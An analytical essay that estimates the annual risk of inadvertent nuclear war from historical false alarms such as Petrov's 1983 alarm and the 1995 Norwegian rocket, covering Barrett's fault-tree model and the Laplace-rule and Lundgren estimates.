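On the night of September 26, 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported four more and classified the five launches as a missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command center, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture did not show the launches, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. An investigation later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

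Petrov had other reasons to doubt the warning. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles, and the satellite system had entered service less than a year before. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that the more reliable ground radars also showed nothing unusual in the minutes that followed.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* goes further, saying that he averted "a panicked retaliation" by not informing his superiors.

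Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a different account. The computer appears to have sent the alarm automatically to the General Staff, the top of the military command, and Petrov's report that it was false then went up the same route. The early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff each had a command center above his, and Podvig finds no evidence that any of the three was preparing to treat the alarm as real.

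Podvig's main argument is that Soviet leaders could not have launched immediately even if they had believed a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that Soviet procedures worked much like American ones, but Podvig argues that Moscow considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough, and Moscow expected enough of its own missiles to survive an attack. In peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders would first have had to send a "preliminary command", which switched on the communication links. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and after a false alarm there would have been none to detect.

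Earlier incidents support this picture:

- In January 1978 a radar commander showing the system to a visiting party official ran it in training mode without telling anyone. The simulated attack from China reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact.
- In March 1979 the system processed the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real one. Neither this alarm nor the one in 1978 set off the launch procedure.
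- In the mid-1970s a malfunction ordered about thirty missile command centers to go on alert. All but one recognized the mistake and ignored the order.

Podvig relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any documents on Soviet accidents are available. He accepts that the system technically allowed a launch based on warning alone, so frightened leaders could have abandoned the policy of waiting. A preliminary command also carried risk, because it gave a reserve command post the authority to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

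Podvig's argument is still the stronger one. For Petrov's alarm to cause a war, three higher command centers would have had to believe in a five-missile attack that the radars did not show, and the leaders would then have had to abandon their plan to wait. War would therefore have been very unlikely even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, though his confirmation would have removed one good reason for the others to doubt it. The incident was a near miss with a low probability of escalation, and it is better evidence of how often such systems fail than of one man preventing a war.

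### Able Archer

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held a command-post exercise called Able Archer 83. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles 2021) describes the exercise's fictional war, which began in Yemen and spread until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Although no sensor failed during the exercise, the fear was that Moscow would think it was cover for a real attack and strike first.

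US-Soviet relations were bad enough to make this plausible. Forden, Podvig and Postol note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet ones. During the exercise, the Soviet Union flew more intelligence missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. The Conversation's article credits an American general, Leonard Perroots, with preventing escalation by choosing not to respond when he learned of the Soviet alert.

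In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that the war scare is a myth. Much of the case that it happened rests on Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence program to detect preparations for a surprise attack, which supposedly convinced Moscow that one was coming. Miles writes that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact officers who followed the exercise were calm about it.

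The two sets of evidence concern different people. Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some air units as a precaution, as SAC did in June 1980 after a false warning, but this doesn't show that the leaders in Moscow expected an attack. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 reported the Soviet alert and still concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Historians who have used documents declassified since then argue that the leaders did see such a danger. Miles's evidence of calm observers and an unfinished intelligence program fits the 1984 conclusion, but it doesn't rule out fear among a few top leaders.

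The Soviet alert is better established than the rest of the story, and it was dangerous because of how the United States might have responded. If Perroots had raised American readiness in reply, each side would have seen the other making real military preparations. A single false alarm from a satellite would then have been much harder to dismiss than it was for Petrov.

### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway toward the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and the warning system seems to have raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much bigger than any launched from that site before.

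The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for sending the preliminary command, to talk to his military leaders about the rocket. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference in which the leaders decided not to fire. On that interpretation, it is the only such case on either side.

Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The news agency that first reported the incident wrongly said that Russian missile defenses had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defenses in that region, and the agency withdrew the report within about an hour.

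If Yeltsin's account is true, a leader faced a warning of this kind once and did not fire. If Podvig is right, the alarm reached a command center in Moscow but cannot be shown to have gone further, and no leader of either country is known to have faced such a decision. In that case, the historical record contains no direct evidence about the leader's decision, the most important step in the accident chain.

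### Launch rules now

The National Security Archive cites Blair's account, from the early 1990s, that warning failures continued in the United States after the repairs of 1980 without leading to alerts.

Russia's official policy has moved closer to launching on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extends this to a massive attack by aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons, and the doctrine does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant partly to leave adversaries uncertain. The reasons that led Moscow to wait for explosions before launching still apply, so the actual procedure may not have changed. If it has, Russia has given up that wait, which was the strongest safeguard in Podvig's account of 1983.

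Podvig identifies two other protections against Soviet false alarms. Officers expected a nuclear war to come only after a long crisis, and they knew their equipment was unreliable. Both protections can weaken. Podvig judges American-Russian hostility to be more intense than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis, which makes a surprise attack more believable. Better equipment should produce fewer false alarms, but officers who trust it may be slower to question those that remain.

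## Barrett's model of war started by a false alarm

In a 2013 model of the United States and Russia, Barrett and colleagues estimated the average risk of inadvertent nuclear war at about 2% a year. They started from the American alarm counts, followed each kind of alarm up to the leaders, and guessed how likely a leader would be to fire on a convincing false alarm. The estimate depends much more on that guess than on the alarm counts, and at most one leader in history has had to decide whether to fire on such an alarm.

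### How the fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram with a failure at the top and its causes underneath. An AND joins causes that must all be present, and an OR joins causes that are each enough on their own. Engineers use fault trees to assess the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants.

The failure at the top of this tree is a launch by either country in response to a false warning. Below it, an OR joins two cases: a launch in a calm period and a launch during a U.S.-Russia crisis. In a calm period, three things must all happen:

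- An alarm becomes serious enough for a threat assessment conference, or its Russian equivalent.
- Senior officers take the alarm to the leaders instead of dismissing it.
- The leaders decide to fire before the supposed warheads land.

The crisis branch has the same three steps, but more alarms can start it. A display conference, the lowest level, normally ends once officers identify the alarm as false. In a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treat an alarm at this level as serious if officers are still investigating it when the time to decide runs out. Either branch can also begin with a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like an attack by the other country.

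To turn the tree into arithmetic, they use a Poisson process, a model of events that happen independently at a constant average rate, like raindrops hitting a roof in steady rain. If events happen at a rate of *x* per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − e^(−xt)

At an average of two events a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 86%. For rare events, the annual probability is almost the same as the rate, so a rate of 0.02 a year gives a probability of 1.98%.

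Rates are easy to combine. At an OR, they add. Two serious alarms a year in the United States and two in Russia make four a year. At an AND, the rate of alarms is multiplied by the probability of each further condition. If one alarm in 150 reaches the leaders, four a year become 0.027 a year, or one every 37 years or so. If the leaders fire on a third of those, launches happen at a rate of 0.9% a year. For each kind of alarm, then,

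launches per year = alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leaders × chance that they fire

and the total is the sum over all kinds of alarm.

This calculation assumes that alarms are independent, which isn't quite true, since a faulty chip caused two alarms in four days in June 1980. Barrett and colleagues also concede that terrorists might choose to attack during a crisis, but in their model an attack coincides with a crisis only by chance.

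### What went into the model

Few of the inputs are well known, so most of them are ranges:

| Input | Values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a U.S.-Russia crisis | Lowest 0%, likeliest 2%, highest 6% | Mainly Hellman's counts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year in each country | American counts, 1977–1983 |
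| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year in each country | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Average time to resolve a display-conference alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, likeliest 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that leaders fire in a calm period | 0% to 100%, average 33% | One case |
| Chance that leaders fire in a crisis | 0% to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

The lowest crisis rate is zero, which allows for the possibility that such crises can no longer happen. The average over the whole range is about 2.7% a year. Barrett and colleagues suspect this is too high because it is based mostly on Cold War history, though they add that relations could get worse.

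With an average length of about three weeks, crises take up only 0.16% of the time, or some 14 hours in an average year. Yet they account for about half the risk in the model, because officers have so little time to resolve an alarm that looks like a submarine attack. If alarms take *y* minutes to resolve on average and the leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is

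e^(−w/y)

The next table applies this formula to the best guesses for decision time in a crisis, when leaders in the model can act on an alarm from one kind of sensor. The average time to resolve an alarm is 3.5 minutes.

| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide | Chance that the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| On the US, by land-based missiles | 20 | 0.3% |
| On the US, by submarine missiles | 3 | 40% |
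| On Russia, by land-based missiles | 16 | 1% |
| On Russia, by submarine missiles | 0 | 100% |

At the average American rate of 143 display conferences a year, each country would have about eight in a three-week crisis. If half of them looked like submarine attacks, the midpoint of the model's range, about six alarms across the two countries would outlast the deadline. In calm periods, the two countries would take more than three years to have that many serious alarms.

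About four of those six alarms would be in Russia, so counting them assumes that Russian procedures work like American ones, which Podvig disputes. If Russia still waits for nuclear explosions before firing, a decision time of zero minutes hardly matters, and about two-thirds of the serious alarms in the crisis branch no longer belong in the calculation.

In the model, terrorism causes few of the alarms that reach the leaders. Barrett and colleagues started from a 2005 survey of security experts by US senator Richard Lugar, in which the most common answer was a 5% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. They then allowed for the chances that terrorists would be responsible, that the target would be the United States or Russia, and that the attack would look like one by the other country. In the base case, alarms caused by terrorism reach the leaders at a median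 rate of about 0.06% a year, compared with about 1% for ordinary false alarms. They think the survey's design probably inflated the answers, so the 0.06% may be too high.

### What the 10,000 calculations gave

A computer drew 10,000 sets of inputs from these ranges and calculated an annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war for each set. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into equally likely slices and takes values from every slice, so that the sample includes extreme values in proportion to their probability.

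Barrett and colleagues ran two versions of the model. The base case allows a launch at any time. The other version rules out a launch in calm periods, on the assumption that leaders would believe a warning only in a crisis.

| Annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war | Base case | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

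The means are higher than the medians because a minority of input sets give very high risks. Someone who accepts the input ranges and wants a single probability for next year should use the mean, which weights every input set equally.

Barrett and colleagues note that their median is about the same as Hellman's estimate of 1% a year, although his covers every cause of nuclear war and theirs covers only false alarms. Their mean, however, is twice his estimate. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because both use Hellman's count of crises.

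If crises begin at a rate of 2.7% a year and cause inadvertent wars at 1% a year, then false alarms alone start a nuclear war in more than a third of crises. The 1% is a rounded mean, so the true share could be from about 36% to 56%. That is at least as high as the lower of Kennedy's odds for 1962, and Kennedy may have meant war of any kind. The share looks too high for a single route to nuclear war, most likely because of the model's 50% chance that leaders fire.

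### Moving submarines and lowering alert levels

The model was built partly to compare ways of reducing the risk. One proposal is to keep missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The other, suggested by Podvig, is for each country to secretly take its missiles off alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never know when it was safe to strike. The table shows each proposal's effect on the median annual probability.

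| Measure | Base case | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines gives officers more time to resolve an alarm. In the model, this helps only during a crisis, because an unresolved display-conference alarm is treated as serious only then. It also helps only if the other country believes that the submarines have moved.

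Barrett and colleagues' result for lower alert follows almost directly from their assumption that a false alarm cannot cause a country at lowered alert to launch. If both countries are at lowered alert half the time, the risk has to fall by about half.

Neither result shows that the measure would make nuclear war less likely overall. A country could persuade its rival that its submarines were far away and then bring them back for a surprise attack. If one side learned to detect when the other was off alert, it would know when to strike. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), where Barrett and his coauthors did this work, wrote that it would need to study the effects on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war, before recommending either measure.

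### How often a leader would fire

To estimate the chance that leaders fire on a false alarm, Barrett and colleagues start from the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, but count alarms instead of years. After *n* false alarms have reached a leader without a launch, the posterior for the chance *p* is

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

and its average is

1/(n + 2)

The same rule gave 1.2% for 81 years without nuclear use, but here there is almost no data to lower the estimate from its starting point of 50%. In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues set *n* at 1 for calm periods, counting the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and at 0 for crises. The averages are therefore one in three for calm periods and one in two for crises.

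The figure for crises is just the average of the prior. Even in calm periods, leaders would have to face 98 such alarms without firing before the rule's estimate fell to 1%. If false alarms hardly ever reach the leaders, that evidence can never accumulate, however cautious the leaders are.

There is good reason to expect leaders to be cautious, because they know that they can retaliate later with whatever survives and that firing on a false alarm would start the war they fear. But these reasons are weaker in a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method's shortcomings may be most obvious at this step, and that they didn't draw on most of the research into how leaders make nuclear decisions.

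Every path through the tree ends with this decision, so the result changes almost in proportion to the chance that leaders fire. The next table rescales the base-case mean, assuming that calm periods and crises each contribute 1% a year, and holds every other input fixed.

| Assumption about leaders | Chance of firing, calm | Chance of firing, crisis | Mean annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, as in the model | 33% | 50% | 2% |
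| Uniform prior, without the 1995 incident | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 25% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Equal weight to each factor of ten, down to one in 100 million | 3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Leaders fire on one alarm in 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.05% |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of fifty. The alarm counts are the same in every row, so nobody can use them to rule out the lower estimates.

Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm ever reached Yeltsin in a form that required a decision. If he is right, the incident is not evidence of a leader's restraint, and removing it raises the estimate. If the alarm did reach Yeltsin, the incident is evidence of restraint, but also evidence that serious alarms sometimes reach leaders. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of a serious alarm reaching leaders with the formula for events that have never happened. Counting the incident there as well would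 change the average chance from 1/(*n* + 2) to 2/(*n* + 2), where *n* is now the number of serious alarms, and would double the calm-period risk from ordinary false alarms. If the incident happened as Yeltsin described, it therefore raises the estimate more than it lowers it.

### Why fewer alarms barely lower the estimate

When Barrett and colleagues assumed that alarm rates were lower than the American counts from 1977 to 1983, the estimated risk fell, but by less than the alarm rates did.

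The reason is the step at which officers decide whether to take an alarm to the leaders. The more alarms officers have dismissed, the lower the estimated chance that they will believe the next one. A lower alarm rate means fewer dismissals since 1975, when the model begins, and therefore a higher estimated chance for each alarm. A simplified calculation, which pools both countries over the model's 37 years, shows how strongly the two effects offset each other:

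| Serious alarms per year | Alarms in 37 years | Chance that one reaches the leaders | Alarms reaching the leaders per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 148 | 0.7% | 0.027 |
| 1 | 37 | 2.6% | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 18% | 0.018 |

Dividing the number of alarms by 40 reduces the rate at which they reach the leaders by only about a third. Unless alarms are very rare, that rate is close to one divided by the number of years in the record. The calm-period estimate therefore depends mainly on how long the world has gone without an alarm reaching the leaders and on the prior for what the leaders would do. This makes it much closer to an estimate from the record alone than it first appears.

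It would be a mistake to conclude that there is little point in preventing false alarms. The test changes the past and future rates together, so it shows what to believe if alarms were always rarer than the counts suggest. A country that repaired its sensors today would still have its long history of dismissed alarms. If officers had dismissed 148 alarms and the rate then fell from four a year to two, the estimated calm-period risk would fall by half. (This assumes that officers stay equally skeptical. They may come to trust a system that rarely fails.)

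The model also exaggerates the uncertainty about the long-run rate of threat assessment conferences, because it treats each year's count as a possible long-run rate. Four of the seven years had no conferences, so four out of seven draws give a rate of zero. But six conferences in seven years could easily come from a steady rate of a little under one a year, with some years at zero by chance. Sampling the yearly counts therefore makes the results more spread out than the data require.

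### Fifty-one years without an inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the absence of any inadvertent nuclear war since 1975, by which time they assume modern warning systems and procedures were in place. For the 37 years to 2012, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is about 8%, compared with 3.6% for 81 years. A mean above 8% would have been a reason to reject their model, but its mean was well below that.

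Extending the record to 2026 gives 51 years and lowers the bound to 5.7%. The base-case mean of 2% is still well below the bound, but a mean of 4% or 5% would also fall below it. If the true risk were 2% a year, there would be a 36% chance of 51 years without an inadvertent war. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 95%, so the record favors the lower figure by less than three to one.

The longer record does count against the model's highest results. If the risk were 7% a year, the top of the model's 90% range, the chance of getting through 51 years without such a war would be only 2.5%. Barrett and colleagues checked their mean against the record but did not give less weight to the sets of inputs that produce such high results, so their mean is probably somewhat too high even if all their input ranges are reasonable.

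They accept that many readers will find a limit of 8% too loose to be a useful test, and suggest that better data on particular inputs would help more. Those data have been hard to get because NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s.

### Unresolved alarms are not wars

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled the sequence of warning and launch during a crisis and compared the time available with NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about 50% of lengthy crises. This figure assumes both a lengthy crisis and launch on warning, so it is not an estimate of the overall risk of war.

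Wallace and colleagues estimated how likely it was that a serious alarm would remain unresolved during a crisis, while a leader was under great pressure to launch. As Barrett and colleagues point out, they did not estimate how often crises happen. Calculating an annual probability of war requires that number and the chance that a leader would launch in response to such an alarm. If a crisis happened once every fifty years, a leader would have about a 1% chance of facing such an alarm each year. The annual risk of war would then be 0.5% if leaders launched half the time, and 0.01% if they launched one time in a hundred.

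An earlier model by Sennott and Crissey left out the leader's decision whether to fire. Marsh criticized it for making retaliation automatic whenever an alarm lasted past the deadline, although people have to approve every step toward a launch. Barrett and colleagues' model meets this objection by making the decision to fire a separate step, but they had no data to estimate how likely a leader would be to fire.

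### The routes outside the tree

The 2013 model covers only false alarms, so even a perfect version would understate the total risk of nuclear war. In a 2016 paper for RAND, an American research organization, Barrett drew fault trees for two other ways Russia could launch by mistake, but this time he gave no probabilities.

One scenario begins with a conventional war near Russia's borders. NATO might send aircraft to attack Russian command posts to win control of the air, without realizing that Russia would see this as an attempt to stop it from using its shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia might then use a small nuclear weapon, and the fighting could escalate.

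The other involves Perimeter, a system from the 1980s that let a reserve command post order a launch once it had detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leaders. A terrorist bomb near Moscow might produce both signs, and so might an asteroid that exploded during a communications failure. About one asteroid a year explodes somewhere in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT, more than the Hiroshima bomb, but very few explode near Moscow. A fully automatic version of Perimeter lacked support among the leaders and never operated, according to Soviet documents that Podvig cites.

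In 2018 Barrett and Baum, joined by Robert de Neufville, tried to include every route. Baum and colleagues describe 14 scenarios in two groups. In six of them, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and chooses to strike first, after a crisis, a war of its own or a proxy war has escalated, either intentionally or inadvertently. The other eight begin with a false belief that a nuclear attack is under way. The total rate of nuclear war is

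λ = (λ_T × P_T) + (λ_F × P_F)

Here λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that one of them does. The terms λ_F and P_F are the corresponding rate and chance for false beliefs of attack. A crisis can raise all four at once by creating more threats, producing more warnings that look real, and making leaders more willing to act on both.

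Baum and colleagues declined to put numbers into this equation. They had collected 60 historical incidents that could help estimate the two rates, but experts disagree about how close those incidents came to nuclear war, and P_T and P_F depend on that. They wrote that any estimate would involve "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite wrong. The same objection applies to the 2013 model's estimate of how often leaders would fire, which covers only one of the decisions that the 14 scenarios would require.

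## Putting near misses and survival into one calculation

Baum and colleagues declined to turn their list of incidents into a probability. The simplest way to do it uses Laplace's rule twice, once for how often near misses happen and once for how often they end in war. Suppose that *N* of the last *T* years contained a near miss and that none of these led to nuclear war. For a record with *N* events in *T* years, the rule puts the chance of another event next year at (*N* + 1)/(*T* + 2). For *N* near misses without a war, it puts the escalation probability at 1/(*N* + 2). The annual probability of nuclear war is the product:

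(N + 1)/(T + 2) × 1/(N + 2)

With 16 near misses in 81 years, the chance of a near miss next year is 17/83, or 20%, and the escalation probability is 1/18, or 5.6%. Their product is 1.1% a year. Ignoring the near misses and applying the rule once, to the 81 years, gives 1/83, or 1.2%.

### Why the length of the list hardly matters

The next table keeps *T* at 81 and changes only the number of near misses. The last row uses the 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues collected, as if each had happened in a different year.

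| Near misses | Chance of one next year | Escalation probability | Annual probability of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 13% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 20% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 73% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

A longer list of near misses makes them look more frequent, but it also makes each one look less dangerous, because the world survived them all. The second effect is strong. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely...* (Grilo, 2024) compares a 50% chance that a near miss escalates with a 5% chance. After 20 near misses without a catastrophe, the evidence favors 5% by about 375,000 to one.

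The two effects nearly cancel, so the product stays close to 1/(*T* + 2) for any list with more than a few entries. For a similar reason, Hellman's count of possible triggers canceled out of his 2008 estimate, and most of the effect of lower alarm rates canceled out in Barrett's model.

The difference between 0.6% and 1.2% comes mostly from the priors. Laplace's rule gives every event a 50% chance before any evidence, so an analyst who splits the path to war into two steps starts from 25% instead of 50%.

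The forecasting group Samotsvety made the same calculation in a comment on Scoblic and Rosenberg's critique of its work. Samotsvety used a list of 16 close calls between 1953 and 2022, which gives a 24% chance of a close call each year. It multiplied this by a chance of just under 6% that a close call ends in a nuclear detonation, which gives 1.4% a year. Laplace's rule also gives 1.4% when applied only to the 69 years without nuclear use.

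Samotsvety did not treat 1.4% as final. The comment adds that early warning systems used to be less reliable and that officers now have a long history of false alarms to learn from, so an estimate ten times lower "doesn't seem crazy". These reasons may be good, but they come from knowledge of the warning systems, not from the number of close calls.

### Evidence that would make the list matter

Near misses are informative when evidence other than survival shows how close they came. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...*, describe Gordon Woo's argument for using near misses to estimate rare risks. Suppose asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year. A century of observations would probably include no strikes, and astronomers who counted only strikes would then underestimate the danger.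 They could estimate it better by also counting the asteroids that passed close by.

This works for asteroids because we can calculate the missing probability from geometry. If an asteroid passes at a random point within ten Earth radii of the planet's center, its chance of hitting is about one in 100, because the Earth covers a hundredth of the area of a circle that size. (This ignores gravity, which pulls in a few more.) Forty such passes in a century would suggest a strike rate of 0.4% a year, and eighty would suggest 0.8%. The estimate rises with the count because the chance of a hit on each pass stays at one in 100 however many asteroids miss.

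Nobody has an equivalent of this geometry for nuclear crises. The blog post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses...* borrows a ratio from other fields, which it estimates at about 100 close calls for each actual event. At that ratio, the chance of at least one nuclear war would have been 15% with 16 near misses, 45% with 60, and 90% with about 230. The post concludes that the chance of nuclear war up to now was very high because it assumes many more near misses than anyone knows about.

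The borrowed ratio is a weak substitute for geometry because it depends on what people in each field count as a close call. A hospital that records every mislabeled bottle will have a much higher ratio than one that records only the bottles a nurse has opened. Lists of nuclear incidents also differ in what they count.

A firm prior about escalation also makes the count matter. In Grilo's general version of the calculation, the escalation probability is

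1/(1/q + N)

where *q* is the value a person assumes before seeing any near misses. Laplace's rule sets *q* at 50%. Someone who is confident in deterrence might set it at 1%. This person's annual estimate over 81 years would be 0.01% with no near misses, 0.18% with 16 and 0.46% with 60. A long list should therefore worry an optimist much more than someone with no opinion. (Grilo writes that near misses can raise the estimate by at most one over the prior chance of a near-miss year. By his own formula, the limit is 1/*q*. Both limits are two under Laplace's rule.)

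In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, Wildeford (2022) sets *q* at 10% and lists ten accidental incidents, which gives an escalation probability of about 5%. He also lets the rate of incidents fall over time, since the latest on his list is the Norwegian rocket of 1995. He estimates a 28% chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032, and about a 2% chance of an accidental nuclear exchange in that decade, or 0.2% a year.

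Most of the gap between this and 1% a year comes from the falling rate. So the dates of near misses can be more informative than their number, if the list is equally complete for every period. A reader of Wildeford's post doubted that it is, because all ten incidents primarily involve the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and the other nuclear states have probably had near misses too. Secrecy may explain some of the apparent decline since 1995.

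### Lundgren's estimate for crises

Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) is a much more detailed attempt to combine near misses with survival. It covers the 66 years after 1945 and three routes to nuclear war: a crisis that leads directly to war, a mishap mistaken for an attack, and a conventional war between great powers that turns nuclear. It leaves out surprise attacks in peacetime, irrational leaders and terrorists.

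For crises, Lundgren starts with the Cuban missile crisis. He averages 41.7%, the middle of Kennedy's range, with Bundy's 1% to get a prior of 21.3% for nuclear war. He assumes that war would first have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would lead to nuclear war. The prior for a provocation is therefore 42.7%.

Lundgren expresses his priors as imaginary past observations. Here he uses half a crisis with a major provocation and 0.672 of a crisis without one, which makes the prior probability of a provocation 0.5/1.172, or 42.7%. (The article prints these two values in the wrong order.) The real crisis passed without a major provocation, so he adds one to the count of crises without one. The estimate for a provocation falls to 0.5/2.172, or 23%, and the estimate for nuclear war falls to 11.5%.

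The 11.5% figure is an estimate of how often crises with the same dangers would end in war, taking into account that this one ended peacefully.

Lundgren next assumes that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. Since these also passed without a major provocation, the estimate falls again, to 7.5% for Cuba, 7.5% for the other crises together, and 14.3% for the two combined.

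He gives an alternative in which the blockade, the downed U-2 and the pursuit of Soviet submarines each carried a small risk of escalating. The danger then doesn't depend on any single provocation, and the total for crises is 19.7%. This fits October 1962 better, because B-59 could have fired its torpedo without an invasion.

The starting odds affect the result more than the choice between these two versions does. The next table shows Lundgren's main calculation repeated with other priors. Each one is the Jeffreys prior plus just enough imaginary observations to reach the chosen odds.

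| Prior chance of nuclear war over Cuba | Chance of war from crises over the whole Cold War |
|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 1.8% |
| 6.5% (midpoint on a logarithmic scale) | 8% |
| 21.3% (Lundgren) | 14.3% |
| 41.7% (middle of Kennedy's range) | 43% |

An ordinary average gives the two men's estimates of 1% and 41.7% equal weight, but the result, 21.35%, is close to half of the larger figure. If Bundy had said one in a million instead of 1%, the average would have fallen only to about 20.85%.

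### One hundred units of mishap risk

Lundgren's second method starts with a list of 20 mishaps that Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, compiled in 1998. Phillips thought the list covered only a fraction of American mishaps and that the Soviets had probably had about as many. Lundgren estimates 40 mishaps during crises and 40 at other times, and adds six known incidents in which leaders might have had to decide whether to launch on warning.

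Some of these mishaps were more likely to fool people than others, so Lundgren gives them weights. An ordinary mishap during a crisis counts as one unit of risk. One outside a crisis counts as half a unit, because people are less ready to believe in an attack. A false warning of missile attack counts as five units, because leaders would have fifteen minutes or less to find the error. He treats the six incidents as eight false warnings, counting Able Archer, which lasted eleven days, as three.

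He then estimates how likely a mistake would be to cause a nuclear war if nobody corrected it in time:

| Kind of mishap | Number | Units of risk | Chance that a mistake leads to war | Units × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in a crisis | 40 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Ordinary, outside a crisis | 40 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| False warning of missile attack | 8 | 40 | 13% to 76% | 21.4 |
| Total | 88 | 100 | 35% on average | 35.4 |

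Lundgren assigns the highest chance, 76%, to Able Archer and to the test data that appeared on American screens in 1979, and the lowest to the Norwegian rocket. Lundgren first set these two values at 80% and 20%, then lowered them because some alarms never reach the highest authority.

The remaining quantity is the chance that a unit of risk produces a mistake. Lundgren starts from a prior of 10%, which he represents as half an imaginary mistake in five imaginary units. He counts one real mistake in the 100 real units, the alarm of September 1983 that Petrov reported as false. Adding the two gives 1.5 mistakes in 105 units, or a 1.4% chance per unit.

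At that rate, we would expect about one and a half mistakes over 100 units. If each mistake has a 35% chance of leading to war, the expected number of nuclear wars is about 0.5. Lundgren allows for uncertainty about the rate, leaves out the 1995 rocket incident because it came after the Cold War, and estimates the mishap risk for the Cold War at 34.9%.

The number of mishaps again has little effect on the estimate. If Lundgren had counted twice as many of every kind, the chance of a mistake per unit would have been about half as large, and the total would have stayed at about 35%. He also reports that leaving out Able Archer lowers the mishap risk only to 33.2%, although the exercise accounts for about a third of the danger in the table. With fewer units, the one mistake implies a higher rate of mistakes for the remaining mishaps.

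### What counts as a mistake

Removing Petrov's alarm from the model, by contrast, cuts the mishap risk from 34.9% to 14.6%. Lundgren calls it by far the most influential observation.

Lundgren counts the incident as a mistake because Petrov had no technical grounds for rejecting the warning. On this reading, the Soviet system had made a real error by building unreliable technology into its procedures, and Petrov happened to misreport the attack as false, contrary to what his superiors expected. Lundgren acknowledges the other reading, in which Petrov was doing his job and correctly identified a false alarm.

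The second reading has better support, since the satellite's picture gave Petrov a technical reason to doubt the alarm and Podvig finds no sign that his superiors were preparing to treat it as real. If the alarm stays in the list but no longer counts as a mistake, the chance per unit is about 0.5%, the same as if it had never happened. The result therefore depends on how an analyst classifies the alarm, and its occurrence alone hardly matters.

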